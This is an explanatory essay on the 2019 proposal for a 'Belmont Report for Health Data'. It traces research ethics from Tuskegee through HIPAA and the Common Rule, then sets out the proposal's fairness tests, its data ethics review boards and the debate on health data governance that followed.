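# "A Belmont Report for Health Data": the 2019 proposal by Parasidis, Pike and McGraw and what followed

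## Before 2019: the Belmont Report and the health data that US rules left out

*A Belmont Report for Health Data* is a three-page opinion article by the lawyers Efthimios Parasidis, Elizabeth Pike and Deven McGraw, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 18 April 2019. Parasidis held posts in law and public health at Ohio State University. Pike worked in the office of the chief information officer at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and McGraw at Ciitizen, a company in Palo Alto, California. They argued that much use of health data in the United States is subject to neither privacy law nor ethics review. They asked for ethical guidance comparable to the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for research on people dated exactly 40 years earlier, 18 April 1979.

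### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

The Belmont Report grew out of the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began to record the course of untreated syphilis in Black men. The study included 600 men, 399 of whom had the disease, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and gave them free meals, medical exams and burial insurance for taking part. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study did not end until 1972, after the Associated Press reported on it and an advisory panel judged it "ethically unjustified".

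Senator Edward Kennedy led hearings on research with human participants in the same period. According to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*, the hearings led to the view that the federal government had a responsibility to protect such people. Congress then passed the National Research Act, which became law on 12 July 1974. The Act created a national commission of eleven members, of whom no more than five could be people who had done research on human subjects. Congress asked the commission to identify the basic ethical principles for such research, write guidelines based on them, and recommend action to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department later became HHS. The Secretary had 60 days to publish each recommendation for comment and another 180 days to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate.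 The Secretary could reject a recommendation but had to publish the reasons.

In the Act, Congress also told the commission to study whether people needed protection in research that the Secretary did *not* regulate and, if they did, to propose a mechanism to Congress. This task bears directly on the 2019 article.

In February 1976 the commissioners spent four days at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, from which the report takes its name. According to Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi (2022), in *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, the theologian Karen Lebacqz proposed seven principles there, the staff philosopher Stephen Toulmin added an eighth (protection of the weak), and the commissioner Joseph Brady reduced them to three. The commission submitted the final version of the report in September 1978.

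The Belmont Report ties each of its three principles to a practice. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are not. It requires informed consent, which means researchers must give people adequate information, make sure they understand it, and avoid coercion or undue influence. Beneficence, which the commission treated as an obligation rather than charity, means doing no harm and making the likely benefits as large, and the likely harms as small, as possible. Reviewers apply it by assessing a study's risks and benefits. The commission wanted them to count pain and injury but also legal, social and economic harm, which is the kind that misuse of personal data tends to cause. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and it requires fair selection of subjects. Researchers should not pick welfare patients,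 racial minorities or people in institutions merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate. The commission's American example was Tuskegee, where the government had used poor, rural Black men to study a disease "by no means confined to that population".

The 2019 proposal rests on an analogy with the sequence that produced the research rules. Congress created the commission, the commission reported, and binding rules followed. In January 1981, HHS amended its policy on human subjects and presented the amendment as a response to the commission's recommendations (HHS 1981). In 1991, 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same core text, which has been called the Common Rule since then. HHS describes its regulations as "based in large part on the Belmont Report".

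The department had already issued its first regulations in May 1974, two months before the Act. In the Act, Congress directed the Secretary to require institutional review boards (IRBs) of grant applicants, without waiting for the commission's advice on them. IRBs are committees that review the ethics of research on human subjects before it begins. Nagai and colleagues conclude that the report's distinctive features did not influence the basic sections of the 1981 regulations, but they find its influence in the rules for gene therapy trials and in the Common Rule of 1991. In 2004 interviews, the people who had worked on the report disagreed about its effect.

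Both accounts can be largely right, since the Belmont Report was only one of the commission's ten reports. Another dealt with IRBs. Many of the recommendations in these reports went into the later regulations, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. The Belmont Report, however, made no specific recommendations for administrative action, and the commission asked the department to adopt it whole as a statement of policy. Its principles were therefore accompanied by a set of concrete proposals, which the Secretary had a statutory duty to answer. Anyone who wants to repeat the Belmont Report's success has to ask how much of it came from the statute rather than the principles.

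### What HIPAA and the Common Rule cover

Two sets of federal rules might protect a person's health data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers data according to who holds them, while the Common Rule covers data according to what someone is doing with them and who pays for that work.

HIPAA's privacy rules bind health plans, most health care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert health information into standard formats. They also bind "business associates", the contractors that handle health information for them. A provider is covered only if it sends information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions, such as billing an insurer. According to HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, anyone else "does not have to comply with the HIPAA Rules". HHS (2002) cited employers and life insurance companies as examples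 of organizations it had no authority to regulate under HIPAA. Even where HIPAA applies, Parasidis and colleagues point out, it requires no ethics review of how an organization collects or uses data.

The Common Rule requires ethics review only if an activity meets certain conditions. The activity must be research, defined as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A federal agency must conduct or support it, as HHS explains. It must also involve a "human subject". Vayena, Gasser and colleagues (2016), in *Elements of a New Ethical Framework for Big Data Research*, quote the definition then in force as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains either data "through intervention or interaction" or "identifiable private information". A revised Common Rule, with a general compliance date of 21 January 2019 according to Columbia University's *Human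 Subjects Research Regulations*, kept both halves of that definition in slightly different words.

Some other rules fill part of the gap. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1981) covers clinical studies that support applications to the Food and Drug Administration, such as an application to market a drug, regardless of who funds the studies. Vayena and colleagues add that Maryland requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, that many universities send privately funded projects to their IRBs anyway, and that many journals require ethics review before publication. None of this applies to a company that analyzes data for its own purposes, publishes nothing and seeks no product approval.

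De-identified health data can also fall outside the rules. Under HIPAA's privacy rules, an organization can de-identify records by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, street addresses, phone numbers and dates more exact than the year, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA then places no limits on how anyone uses the records. The Common Rule has no such checklist, but its effect is similar. If a researcher uses only existing records that identify nobody and doesn't interact with the people in them, either the research doesn't involve a "human subject" or the researcher can apply for an exemption from IRB review.

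### One prescription, several holders

When a woman fills a prescription for an antidepressant, HIPAA limits what the pharmacy may do with the record because the pharmacy is a health care provider that bills electronically. HIPAA also limits what her insurer, the clearinghouse that reformats the claim and the contractor that stores the pharmacy's files may do with it.

Now the pharmacy strips out the identifiers and sells the record, along with millions of others, to a data company. HIPAA no longer applies to the record. The Common Rule does not apply either, because the company spends its own money, holds no identifiable information and has no contact with the woman. If the company only wants to help drug makers target their advertising, its work probably also falls outside the rule's definition of "research."

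A university scientist then obtains the same file. Unlike the earlier uses, this is federally funded research, but the scientist has no contact with the woman and cannot tell who she is, so the project can go ahead without full IRB review.

Next, a social media company buys the file and tries to match its rows to its users' profiles. Parasidis and colleagues report that Facebook sought to do this with patient records in 2018, and that HIPAA did not prevent it. If a match succeeds, the record is linked to a name again, but it does not regain HIPAA's protection because HIPAA does not cover social media companies.

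Experts disagree about how often such matching would succeed. Vayena and colleagues cite a study of credit card data, stripped of the usual identifiers, in which the dates and places of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the people. A record de-identified by HIPAA's checklist contains no exact dates or small areas, so the result does not apply directly to the woman's prescription. Tene and Polonetsky, in *Beyond IRBs*, describe a continuing dispute between "hawks", who think effective anonymization is no longer possible, and "doves", who think de-identification is a good way to reduce risk. Either way, a company that already knows a lot about its users is better placed to find a match than a stranger.

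Health information can fall outside the rules even when it identifies the patient. The woman may type the name of the drug and her dosing times into a reminder app, or look up its side effects in a search engine. She may sign a form that lets a life insurer see her pharmacy records. Each of these companies knows who she is and what she takes, but HIPAA does not apply unless the app works on behalf of her doctor or health plan. Nor does it apply to a retailer that infers her condition from her shopping. General privacy and consumer protection law still governs these companies, though Tene and Polonetsky complain that its limits rest on vague concepts such as "unfairness".

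### The Facebook experiment and the first proposals for review

A Facebook experiment that did not involve medical records made the gap in ethics review famous. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, and counted the emotional words in what they wrote. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly more gloomily, and the reverse also held. When researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published this "emotional contagion" study in 2014, it caused an outcry because the users had not known they were part of an experiment. Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics review of big data research*, list the criticisms: no ethical oversight, no research consent, violation of privacy, emotional harm, and risk to vulnerable people such as adolescents.

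US law had not required a review of Facebook's study. Ferretti and colleagues give two reasons. First, the data counted as non-identifiable and the researchers did not engage directly with the users. Second, employees of a private company did part of the work, and their research falls under looser rules. The first reason is hard to reconcile with what Facebook did, because changing what people see to find out how they react looks very much like an "intervention". Vayena and colleagues treat it as one, and think the study would almost certainly have needed an IRB's approval if a federal grant had funded it.

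Tene and Polonetsky, both of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, call federal funding "an arbitrary trigger for ethical review" and warn that it could let academics "launder" research through companies to escape their own IRBs. They also do not think the Belmont principles can simply carry over to data research. Researchers can ask each participant in a clinical trial for consent, but they cannot ask each of the millions of people in a database. Weighing benefits against harms is also difficult when people disagree about whether collecting data is itself a harm.

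The law professor Ryan Calo had already proposed "Consumer Subject Review Boards" for company research in 2013, and a 2015 White House draft bill, which never became law, included a Privacy Review Board. Tene and Polonetsky set out the questions that anyone designing such a board would have to settle, but did not offer a finished design. The questions were what the board reviews, who sits on it, when it steps in, which principles it applies, and where to draw the line for research that affects people without using their personal data. Most of these choices involve trade-offs. A board inside the company knows the business and can follow a project over time, but outsiders may not trust it. An external board is more credible and could serve small firms that cannot afford their own, but companies will hesitate to show it their trade secrets. Review before a project starts can prevent harm, but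 data researchers often form their hypotheses only after exploring the data, so they have little to show a board in advance.

Vayena and colleagues wrote their essay for a workshop that the same think tank held in December 2015, and they were more willing to make recommendations. Their framework has five elements. Oversight should cover all research on human subjects, however it is funded, at every stage from data collection to reuse. Regulators should define terms such as privacy and sensitivity, and stop drawing a sharp line between identifiable and non-identifiable data. Review boards should assess risks and benefits systematically, including benefits to society. Researchers should use safeguards beyond consent and de-identification. Finally, the degree of oversight should fit the project.

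Their example for the last point is tiered access. Anyone could see summary statistics produced with a formal guarantee of privacy, approved researchers could run analyses on a protected server, and only those who had applied for access to the raw records could work with them, in a monitored environment. To reduce the IRBs' workload, consumer review boards or cooperatives in which people manage their own data could do some of the work.

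They wanted researchers, companies, regulators, ethicists, journal editors and research subjects to develop the framework together. Its norms would begin as general guidelines and might later become formal codes of practice. They did not say who should convene the group or who would have to respond to its recommendations, as the Secretary had to respond to the commission's after 1974.

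## The 2019 article: its argument, its test of fairness and its proposed review boards

Like Vayena and colleagues before them, Parasidis and colleagues did not say who should convene the people who would write the guidance they wanted, and left the writing to unspecified "stakeholders". They said more about why consent cannot make a use of data ethical and who might judge instead. They argued that companies can legally use health data without an ethics review, and that some of these uses harm people. Asking users for permission does little to prevent the harm, because most of them agree without reading. Someone other than the user should therefore judge whether a use is fair while the organization is still deciding on it.

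### The harms

Parasidis and colleagues warn of misuse of private information, re-identification, discrimination, health profiling and incidental findings, which are signs of illness that an analyst finds while looking for something else. They give two commercial cases as examples but cite no source for either, and both cases look milder in documents from the time.

Parasidis, Pike and McGraw write that Facebook's 2018 plan to match patient records with its users' profiles involved buying the records and building health profiles of the users. Meyer (2018) mentions no purchase in *Facebook Decides Now's Not a Great Time to Harvest Patients' Medical Data*, which summarizes a CNBC report. He writes that Facebook had been talking to Stanford Medical School and others about a data-sharing agreement for a research project on heart disease. Facebook said the work had not gone beyond planning and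 it had received no data. It put the plan on hold during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that may have obtained data on 87 million Facebook users.

The matching would have relied on "hashing". A hospital would have run each patient's name through an algorithm that turns it into a scrambled code, which nobody can turn back into the name. Facebook would have run its users' names through the same algorithm and looked for identical codes, so it could have attached the records to named users even though they arrived without names. The project also had a medical aim. One idea was that an elderly patient with few Facebook friends might need more care at home after surgery. The article does not mention this potential benefit, which an ethics board would have had to weigh.

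The insurance example also needs correcting. Parasidis and colleagues write that life insurers were moving to contracts that "instruct policyholders" to wear health monitors, and that insurers could raise premiums based on the readings but had no duty to warn customers about their health. They name no insurer. Seven months earlier, John Hancock (2018) had announced that all its life insurance policies would come with Vitality, a program that rewards customers for exercise, healthy eating and checkups. The basic version was free. A fuller version, which cost $2 a month on some policies, offered savings of up to 15% on annual premiums and a free Fitbit or a cheap Apple Watch to record activity. The company described wearables as optional.

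This insurer offered a discount for taking part and did not require anyone to wear a device. The difference may matter less than it seems, because customers who decline pay more than those who accept. The savings also depend on how much a customer participates, so someone too ill to exercise will probably save less. A discount also does not address the complaint about health warnings.

Privacy concerns may also harm patients less directly, by leading them to avoid care or keep things from their doctors. In *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor*, about 15% of US respondents in both 2011 and 2014 reported withholding information from a medical provider over privacy or security concerns. Patients also withhold information for other reasons. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 US adults online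 and found that most had held back at least one of seven types of relevant information. The most common reasons included not wanting to be judged or to hear how harmful their behavior was, which ethics review of data companies would not address.

### Why consent is not enough

Privacy laws rely heavily on notice and consent, which allows data to be used if people were told about the use and agreed to it. Parasidis and colleagues write that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act both emphasize this approach, along with a right to have data deleted. They call notice and consent essential but insufficient. People click "agree" because they want the product quickly. Even those who read the terms may lack the time or expertise to judge them, so the law leaves the ethical assessment to users who cannot make it well.

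The European evidence for this is thin. The article cites "research" suggesting that most Europeans click "OK" rather than choose which data to share. The claim is plausible, but its source is one sentence in *A Big Choice for Big Tech*, an essay by Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge on the market power of technology companies, and the essay cites no study for it. The essay's remedy also fits poorly with the article. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge wanted to force dominant companies to share data with competitors after removing personal identifiers, which would put more de-identified data into circulation.

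In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Bietti supports the article's view of the law. Bietti argues that European courts and data protection authorities keep putting consent and user control at the center of the GDPR without asking whether that is fair or effective. This moves the burden of governance onto users and suits the industry.

Guggenberger (2024), in *Consent as Friction*, takes a more favorable view of consent. Several US states have laws that set demanding consent requirements for biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Guggenberger argues that these requirements have thrown "sand in the gears" of data collection. If so, a consent rule can protect even people who never read the form, because it makes their data harder to collect.

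Parasidis and colleagues would not necessarily disagree, because they also want stricter standards for consent. They recommend plain language, default settings that protect privacy, and "layered notice", a short summary of the main terms with links to the details. They also want people to be able to refuse data collection and still use the product, which would change what companies can ask of users more than the other recommendations would.

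Still, friction only reduces the amount of data a company collects, and it can hinder medical research as easily as advertising. One person also cannot consent for everyone else the data affects. An insurer could use data from some residents to price a whole neighborhood out of coverage, including people who shared nothing.

### Fairness to individuals

Parasidis and colleagues therefore add fairness, in two forms. A use is fair to the people who supplied the data if it matches their reasonable expectations and they could reasonably have foreseen it from the context in which the organization first collected the data. By this test, researchers may fairly use wearable data to study health outcomes, but using it for surveillance unrelated to health is unethical.

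Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already applied a similar test to a medical project. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), a hospital trust gave Google's AI company DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients to test a system for detecting acute kidney injury. The regulator found that the patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use, even though it had a health purpose, and that the trust had not told them enough.

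The case also shows a difficulty with the test. If the trust could have solved the problem by informing patients better, a company can make almost any use "expected" by announcing it. If an announcement isn't enough, someone has to decide which expectations are reasonable, regardless of what the company has announced. The article's use of the word "reasonable" suggests that the authors intended the stricter reading, but they do not say who decides.

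Parasidis, Pike and McGraw cite a survey about what people find acceptable, in which David Grande and co-authors (2013) asked 3,336 US adults how willing they would be, on a scale from 1 to 10, to share their electronic health information. Each person rated six of 18 scenarios, which varied the use (research, quality improvement or marketing), the user (a university hospital, a company or a public health department) and whether the data included genetic information about cancer risk. The researchers compared the ratings to estimate how much each feature mattered. The use accounted for 64% of the importance, the user for 33% and the genetic information for 3%. Willingness was about 1.6 points lower for marketing than for research.

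This supports the article's statement that people care more about how others use their data than about who uses them. It gives weaker support to its statement that people widely accept public health as a legitimate use, because public health was not one of the three uses tested. Public health departments appeared only as users, and respondents were about half a point less willing to share with them than with university hospitals. The survey also concerned electronic health information, so it provides little evidence about shopping records or search histories.

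Hispanic and African American respondents distinguished less between uses than white respondents did. A board that relied on the average answer could therefore misjudge what some groups think, and the article doesn't specify whose expectations should count when groups differ. The public also still cares about consent when the purpose is good. HealthDay's *Support for Electronic Health Information Varies With Use* (2014) reports a later survey of 3,064 people by Grande and colleagues, in which both consent and purpose affected support.

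### Fairness to society, and the comparison with Belmont

Fairness to society requires that organizations use health data for the public good and do not cause or worsen inequities. Parasidis and colleagues approve of mining social media to track public health. They think it may be ethical to collect data on the social determinants of health, such as income and housing, to plan public health programs, but that using the same data to set insurance premiums or exclude neighborhoods from coverage would be unfair. They add that data holders can be "mindful fiduciaries", who put the interests of others first, but they do not make this a legal duty.

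Despite its title, the article contains no numbered list of principles. Its text mentions the Belmont Report once, as a precedent, and never names respect for persons, beneficence or justice, but its proposals parallel all three. Plain notices, real consent and regard for people's expectations reflect respect for persons. The call for reviewers to weigh a project's benefits and risks corresponds to beneficence. Fairness to society resembles justice, but the Belmont commission worried mainly about which people researchers chose to study, while Parasidis and colleagues worry about what organizations do to people with the data afterwards.

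The larger difference is that the commission defined its principles and tied each to a practice. In the 2019 article, Parasidis, Pike and McGraw gave examples of fair and unfair uses of health data and asked others to define the boundary properly. Pike later worked out a fuller framework.

### Who would review the data

Parasidis and colleagues are more specific about institutions. They consider four forms of review and admit a weakness in each.

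Some hospitals and data brokers already had data ethics officers, employees who look at ethical questions beyond compliance with HIPAA. Parasidis, Pike and McGraw knew of only a handful of such institutions, and nobody had studied how many officers there were or whether they made a difference. An officer can make a difference only if they recognize a problem and explain it, and their employer is willing to act.

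Federal agencies have disclosure review boards, which check data before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that these boards consider ethical as well as legal issues. But the boards do not examine how an agency collects data or uses them internally.

Universities and other institutions could also widen the work of their IRBs, or of the data and safety monitoring boards that oversee clinical trials, to include data projects that legally need no review. The United States already has many IRBs, around 6,000 according to an estimate in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. Parasidis and colleagues concede that these boards would need a much broader mandate and more expertise. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* likewise describes research based on new information technology as particularly challenging for IRBs and as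 lacking clear standards. IRBs also belong mainly to academic institutions, so this option would miss many of the apps, retailers and insurers that the article is about.

The remaining option is a new body, the data ethics review board, which public agencies and private companies could both set up. It would review projects that collect, analyze, share or sell health data, and so would cover more than a disclosure review board does. Its members could include project developers, data analysts, ethicists and representatives of the people in the data. They would ask about:

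- the benefits and risks of the proposed use
- the project's protocols and its effect on society
- the policies on access, privacy and security

The article does not say who appoints the board members or whether a company must obey them. A company could therefore choose a friendly board and still overrule it. The article also leaves unclear whether a developer may vote on his or her own project.

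NIST's guidance on disclosure review boards shows what the answers might look like. It was still a draft when the article appeared, according to the document history in NIST's *SP 800-188 (Draft)*. In the final version, NIST (2023) recommends a written charter that sets out how members are chosen and removed, how long they serve, and who, if anyone, can overrule the board. It also recommends that approvals expire and that the people who de-identified a dataset not review the result. One of NIST's examples is the Census Bureau, whose board had 12 voting members in 2022, most of them representing the bureau's own offices and programs. Staff who dislike a decision can appeal to a policy committee, which has several times told the board to change how it handled a request. A data ethics review board would need rules at least as detailed, since a company may have more money at stake than an agency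 publishing statistics.

### Capture, courts and the order of action

Parasidis and colleagues acknowledge that both ethics officers and boards are open to "capture", where a reviewer comes to serve the institution it is supposed to check. They compare this with the complaint that IRBs go through formalities and protect institutions more than research participants. *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff* quotes a critic who likewise says IRBs seem "especially focused on protecting universities and research centers". These are opinions and do not measure how often capture happens. But the danger is probably greater in a company that pays its reviewers and profits when they approve a project.

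The article proposes legal accountability. Courts could examine whether a board's findings were legitimate and whether the organization had followed its reasonable recommendations, which would give the board's advice some force. But the proposal is only one sentence long and leaves out who could sue and what a court could order. Patients will also rarely discover that a company has misused their de-identified records. If ethics review stayed voluntary, court review could backfire, because a cautious company could avoid the courts by having no board or by encouraging its board to recommend nothing definite.

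Court review would therefore work best alongside a law that makes ethics review compulsory. Ideally, the authors write, laws and regulations would require everyone involved to assess the ethical concerns their activities raise. Regulators could act sooner by issuing guidance that encourages structured review. Without a law or guidance, organizations could start on their own. The authors admit that review costs money but expect it to build trust, prevent a public backlash and encourage people to share data.

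Parasidis was firmer in the university's press release, saying that the law should mandate ethical deliberation. Even under such a law, a company could comply by carefully discussing a project that its own reviewers thought unfair and then going ahead with it.

### A wellness program before the board

Parasidis and colleagues give the example of an employer that collects health data through a workplace wellness program. They think it may be fair for the employer to use the data to design wellness options that improve health. But they say that selling the data to marketers or political operatives, or using them in decisions about promotions and bonuses, is "unlikely to pass ethical muster".

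According to HHS's *Workplace Wellness*, HIPAA already protects data from a workplace wellness program if the program is part of a group health plan, but not if the employer offers it directly. For programs within a health plan, HIPAA Journal reports an official's explanation that employers may not disclose the data for employment-related actions or use them for marketing. An ethics board would therefore add the most protection where the employer offers the program directly.

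A hypothetical warehouse company, for example, might give 4,000 workers wristbands that record their steps and sleep. Its review board would consist of a developer, a data analyst, an ethicist and a worker elected by the staff.

The wellness team wants to know which warehouses have the worst sleepers, so it can offer help there. Workers would expect this. The board approves, provided the team sees only averages for large groups.

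The personnel department then asks for individual sleep scores to help it choose supervisors. The board refuses because nobody who put on a wristband to sleep better would have foreseen that use, and it would penalize people with sleep disorders or new babies.

A university asks a company for de-identified records from workers' wristbands to study shift work and heart disease. The article favors health research with wearable data, but the company never told the workers that their data might be used for research. Given the Royal Free case, the review board would be wise to have the company ask the workers first and let them refuse without losing the wristband.

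Finally, the operations manager wants to use the averages to redesign the night shift. This might help the workers who sleep worst, but it might also give the company a reason to cut night work, which pays extra. Reasonable workers could disagree about whether they should have expected such a use, so the board cannot clearly decide whether it is fair to individuals. To judge fairness to society, the board would focus on the night workers, who earn the least in this company, but it would still have no method for weighing better sleep against lower pay. The elected worker and the developer may well vote differently, and the result would then depend on who chose the other two members.

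Suppose the board approves a trial on the condition that no night worker loses income, and the manager ignores that condition. HIPAA does not apply, and the court review proposed in the article would help the workers only if a legislature had already given them the right to sue.

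## Replies since 2020: which principles, what kind of review and who should enforce it

The 2019 article seems to have had little direct influence on the debate about company data that followed. In *Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data*, McCoy, Allen and colleagues (2023) recommend ethics officers and review boards much like the ones the 2019 article described, but they do not cite it. They respond instead to a longer article that Pike published alone in 2020. Spector-Bagdady and Price (2023) cite the 2019 article in *Translating Commercial Health Data Privacy Ethics into Change*, an editorial in the same journal issue, but do not discuss it. There is no sign that any government body responded to the 2019 article. No statute required a response, whereas one had required the Secretary to respond to the national commission.

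### Should the principles be Belmont's?

Pike (2020), in *Defending Data*, widened the subject from health data to almost any record of a person's life, including card purchases, taps on a phone and drives across a bridge. She argued that US privacy laws leave much of this unprotected, and that all of them exempt de-identified data even though the growing number of public datasets makes it easier to re-identify people. She also found the existing ethical frameworks inadequate, and wrote that the Belmont Report was "generally ill-suited" to a "complex, networked data landscape". She proposed a framework called CRAFT, whose principles she developed from the shortcomings of the older frameworks. She meant it to guide decisions about all kinds of data and to provide a foundation for later legislation.

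This apparent reversal may be consistent with "A Belmont Report for Health Data", which she had helped to write a year earlier. The 2019 article used the Belmont Report as a precedent but never adopted its three principles by name. Someone can want a document that does for data what the Belmont Report did for research and still think the original has the wrong contents.

McCoy and colleagues defend the contents. They agree with Pike that some applications of the principles, such as asking each individual for informed consent, do not suit personal data. But they argue that the principles themselves still pick out the ethical questions that matter, and that the Common Rule has shown they can support lasting policy. Their own framework, Ethical Data Practices, has six principles:

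- **Minimizing harm.** A company weighs the benefits and harms of a practice, drops it if the harms are greater, and reduces the risks even if they are not.
- **Fairly distributing benefits and burdens.** It avoids practices that exploit or discriminate against particular groups, and promotes fair access to the benefits.
- **Respecting individual autonomy.** It honors people's considered choices, within the limits set by harm and fairness.
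- **Transparency.** It discloses why it collects data, who receives them, what the foreseeable risks are and how it reduces them.
- **Accountability.** It answers to standards that the public or regulators can enforce with sanctions.
- **Inclusion.** It gives affected people a real chance to shape its policies.

Harm, fairness and autonomy closely match Belmont's beneficence, justice and respect for persons. McCoy and colleagues added the other three principles because the Belmont-like ones often conflict, and companies need a fair way to decide between them.

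They also turn the principles into instructions. Companies should collect and keep less data, offer fewer but more meaningful choices, and describe their practices in a short statement for users and a full policy for watchdogs. They should also assess how their practices affect society, and involve the people affected. A running app, for example, may record a user's route during a run but should not track them for the rest of the day. The standard is what the user requested or could reasonably anticipate, which is nearly the test that Parasidis and colleagues proposed in 2019.

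Interviews with researchers give McCoy and colleagues some support. For *First do no harm* (2020), Favaretto, De Clercq and colleagues interviewed 39 academics in Switzerland and the United States, mostly sociologists and psychologists, about research with large datasets. The academics generally found the traditional principles suitable but hard to apply. However, only three cited the Belmont Report or the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's guidelines for research, while 19 mentioned informed consent. Informed consent was the main thing these academics had taken from the tradition, and Pike and her critics agree that it does not work well for data.

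### The brother who never took the test

Data about one person often reveal facts about others. McCoy and colleagues borrow the term "privacy externality" for this effect, which is a good test of the disagreement. Suppose a woman sends a saliva sample to a genetic testing company and agrees to share her results with researchers. The company finds an inherited variant that raises the risk of cancer. Her brother has never dealt with the company, but anyone who can link the result to her can infer that he has about a 50% chance of carrying the variant too.

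Consent cannot settle this case. The woman cannot consent for her brother, and if the company also needed his consent, any relative could stop her from sharing her own results. But the Belmont principles involve more than consent. The national commission recognized that research can affect a subject's family and society at large, although it gave special weight to the subject's own risks. A reviewer who takes beneficence seriously therefore has to consider how sharing the results could affect the brother.

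The US regulations are narrower than the principles. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that HHS tells IRBs they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This supports McCoy and colleagues, because it suggests that part of the problem is how the government applied the principles.

Their framework also gives a sensible answer, because it allows autonomy only within the limits of harm and fairness. The woman may let vetted researchers study her data, but the company may not sell the data to a life insurer that would charge her brother more. The Belmont Report does not rank its principles this way.

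A harder case arises when no single person's data do any damage. Suppose a retailer learns to predict depression from the purchases of a million volunteers, then applies the prediction to a man who never volunteered. The prediction would be just as good if any one volunteer had refused. A reviewer who asked how each volunteer's participation affects other people would therefore find almost no harm in any single case.

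Viljoen argues in *Democratic Data* that the purpose of data production in a digital economy is to put people into "population-based relations" with one another. On that view, the reviewer has to judge the prediction and its use as a whole. McCoy and colleagues ask companies to do this in their social impact assessments, which cover effects on groups. Someone working with the Belmont Report's categories could easily overlook the man, because he is not a research subject.

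McCoy and colleagues have the stronger argument about principles, since harm and fairness are enough to explain what is wrong in both cases. But Pike's criticism still holds against anyone who would apply the Belmont Report as it stands. McCoy and colleagues had to add the parts of the 2023 framework that help most with networked data: the limits on autonomy, the assessment of groups and the role for affected people.

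McCoy and colleagues say that companies should stop selling data for uses of low social value, such as targeted advertising, but may share them for valuable ones, such as medical research. They leave the hardest judgments open, saying that someone must decide case by case which uses are valuable. It therefore matters a great deal who decides and whether anyone can overrule the decision.

### Can companies police themselves?

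McCoy and colleagues do not think self-regulation is enough, but they would use it until the United States has a comprehensive federal privacy law. They would then keep it to support the law, because regulators cannot watch every decision inside a company. They expect some companies to cooperate in order to protect their reputations, avoid stricter rules, reduce the cost of complying with later laws, or attract customers who care about privacy.

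They also argue that some restraint would cost little. In one survey of digital publishers, most respondents said that behavioral advertising, which targets people according to their past activity, had brought no notable benefit, and 23% said it had reduced their advertising revenue. But the companies that sell the targeting have more to lose than publishers do.

Spector-Bagdady and Price think that companies have had plenty of time to regulate themselves and have not done so. About 80% of Americans say that the risks of companies collecting their data outweigh the benefits. McCoy and colleagues see this as a market opportunity for companies that commit to ethical practices. Spector-Bagdady and Price start from the same figure but reply that a company that protects privacy well can expect few extra customers, because people do not act on their concern. Only about one consumer in 1,000 visits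 a website's terms of service, or one in 10,000 if it takes two clicks, and the median time spent reading a policy is 29 seconds. Giving people finer control over their data can even lead them to share more.

They argue that the threat of regulation has not been a strong enough incentive either. They cite Google, which published ethical principles for AI but, by their account, fired both leaders of its ethical AI team after one of them raised concerns about biased data. The case illustrates how little published principles can help employees who try to apply them, though it involves only one company and the dispute was not about health data.

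The evidence about consumers is a serious problem for the idea that privacy sells. It is less relevant to hospitals and large employers, which negotiate contracts with data companies and can afford lawyers to read them. McCoy and colleagues want companies to regulate themselves by adopting ethical standards until Congress acts, but one incentive they rely on is the companies' wish to keep Congress from acting. If that incentive worked well, it could delay the law that McCoy and colleagues consider necessary.

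### An agency, the courts or the hospitals

Parasidis called for a regulator in a 2023 commentary, *The Urgent Need for a U.S. Data Protection Agency*. The 2019 article had relied mainly on review inside organizations, backed by courts and legislation. According to Spector-Bagdady and Price, the commentary examines the disputes blocking a comprehensive law. Lawmakers disagree about whether consumers should be able to sue companies, whether federal law should override more protective state laws, and how much power to give enforcement agencies.

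McCoy and colleagues also suggest that a federal data agency, such as the one proposed in a Senate bill, the Data Protection Act of 2020, could consult the public about acceptable uses of data, much as the Food and Drug Administration consults patients about the tradeoffs between a drug's benefits and risks. This would answer the question of whose expectations are "reasonable" better than the 2019 article did, because an agency can consult a representative group more easily than a company can.

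McGraw, the third author of the 2019 article, wrote a 2021 article with K. D. Mandl about learning health systems, which study their own records to improve care. Its title, which begins *Privacy Protections to Encourage Use*, presents privacy as a way to get more use out of data.

A law would not guarantee good review. Spector-Bagdady and Price support regulation, but they cite a 2015 book in which Schneider argued that the IRB system created to carry out the Belmont principles is unaccountable, inconsistent and largely a failure. McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, cite the Common Rule as a success. The rule has lasted, but we cannot judge from this how well IRBs protect people.

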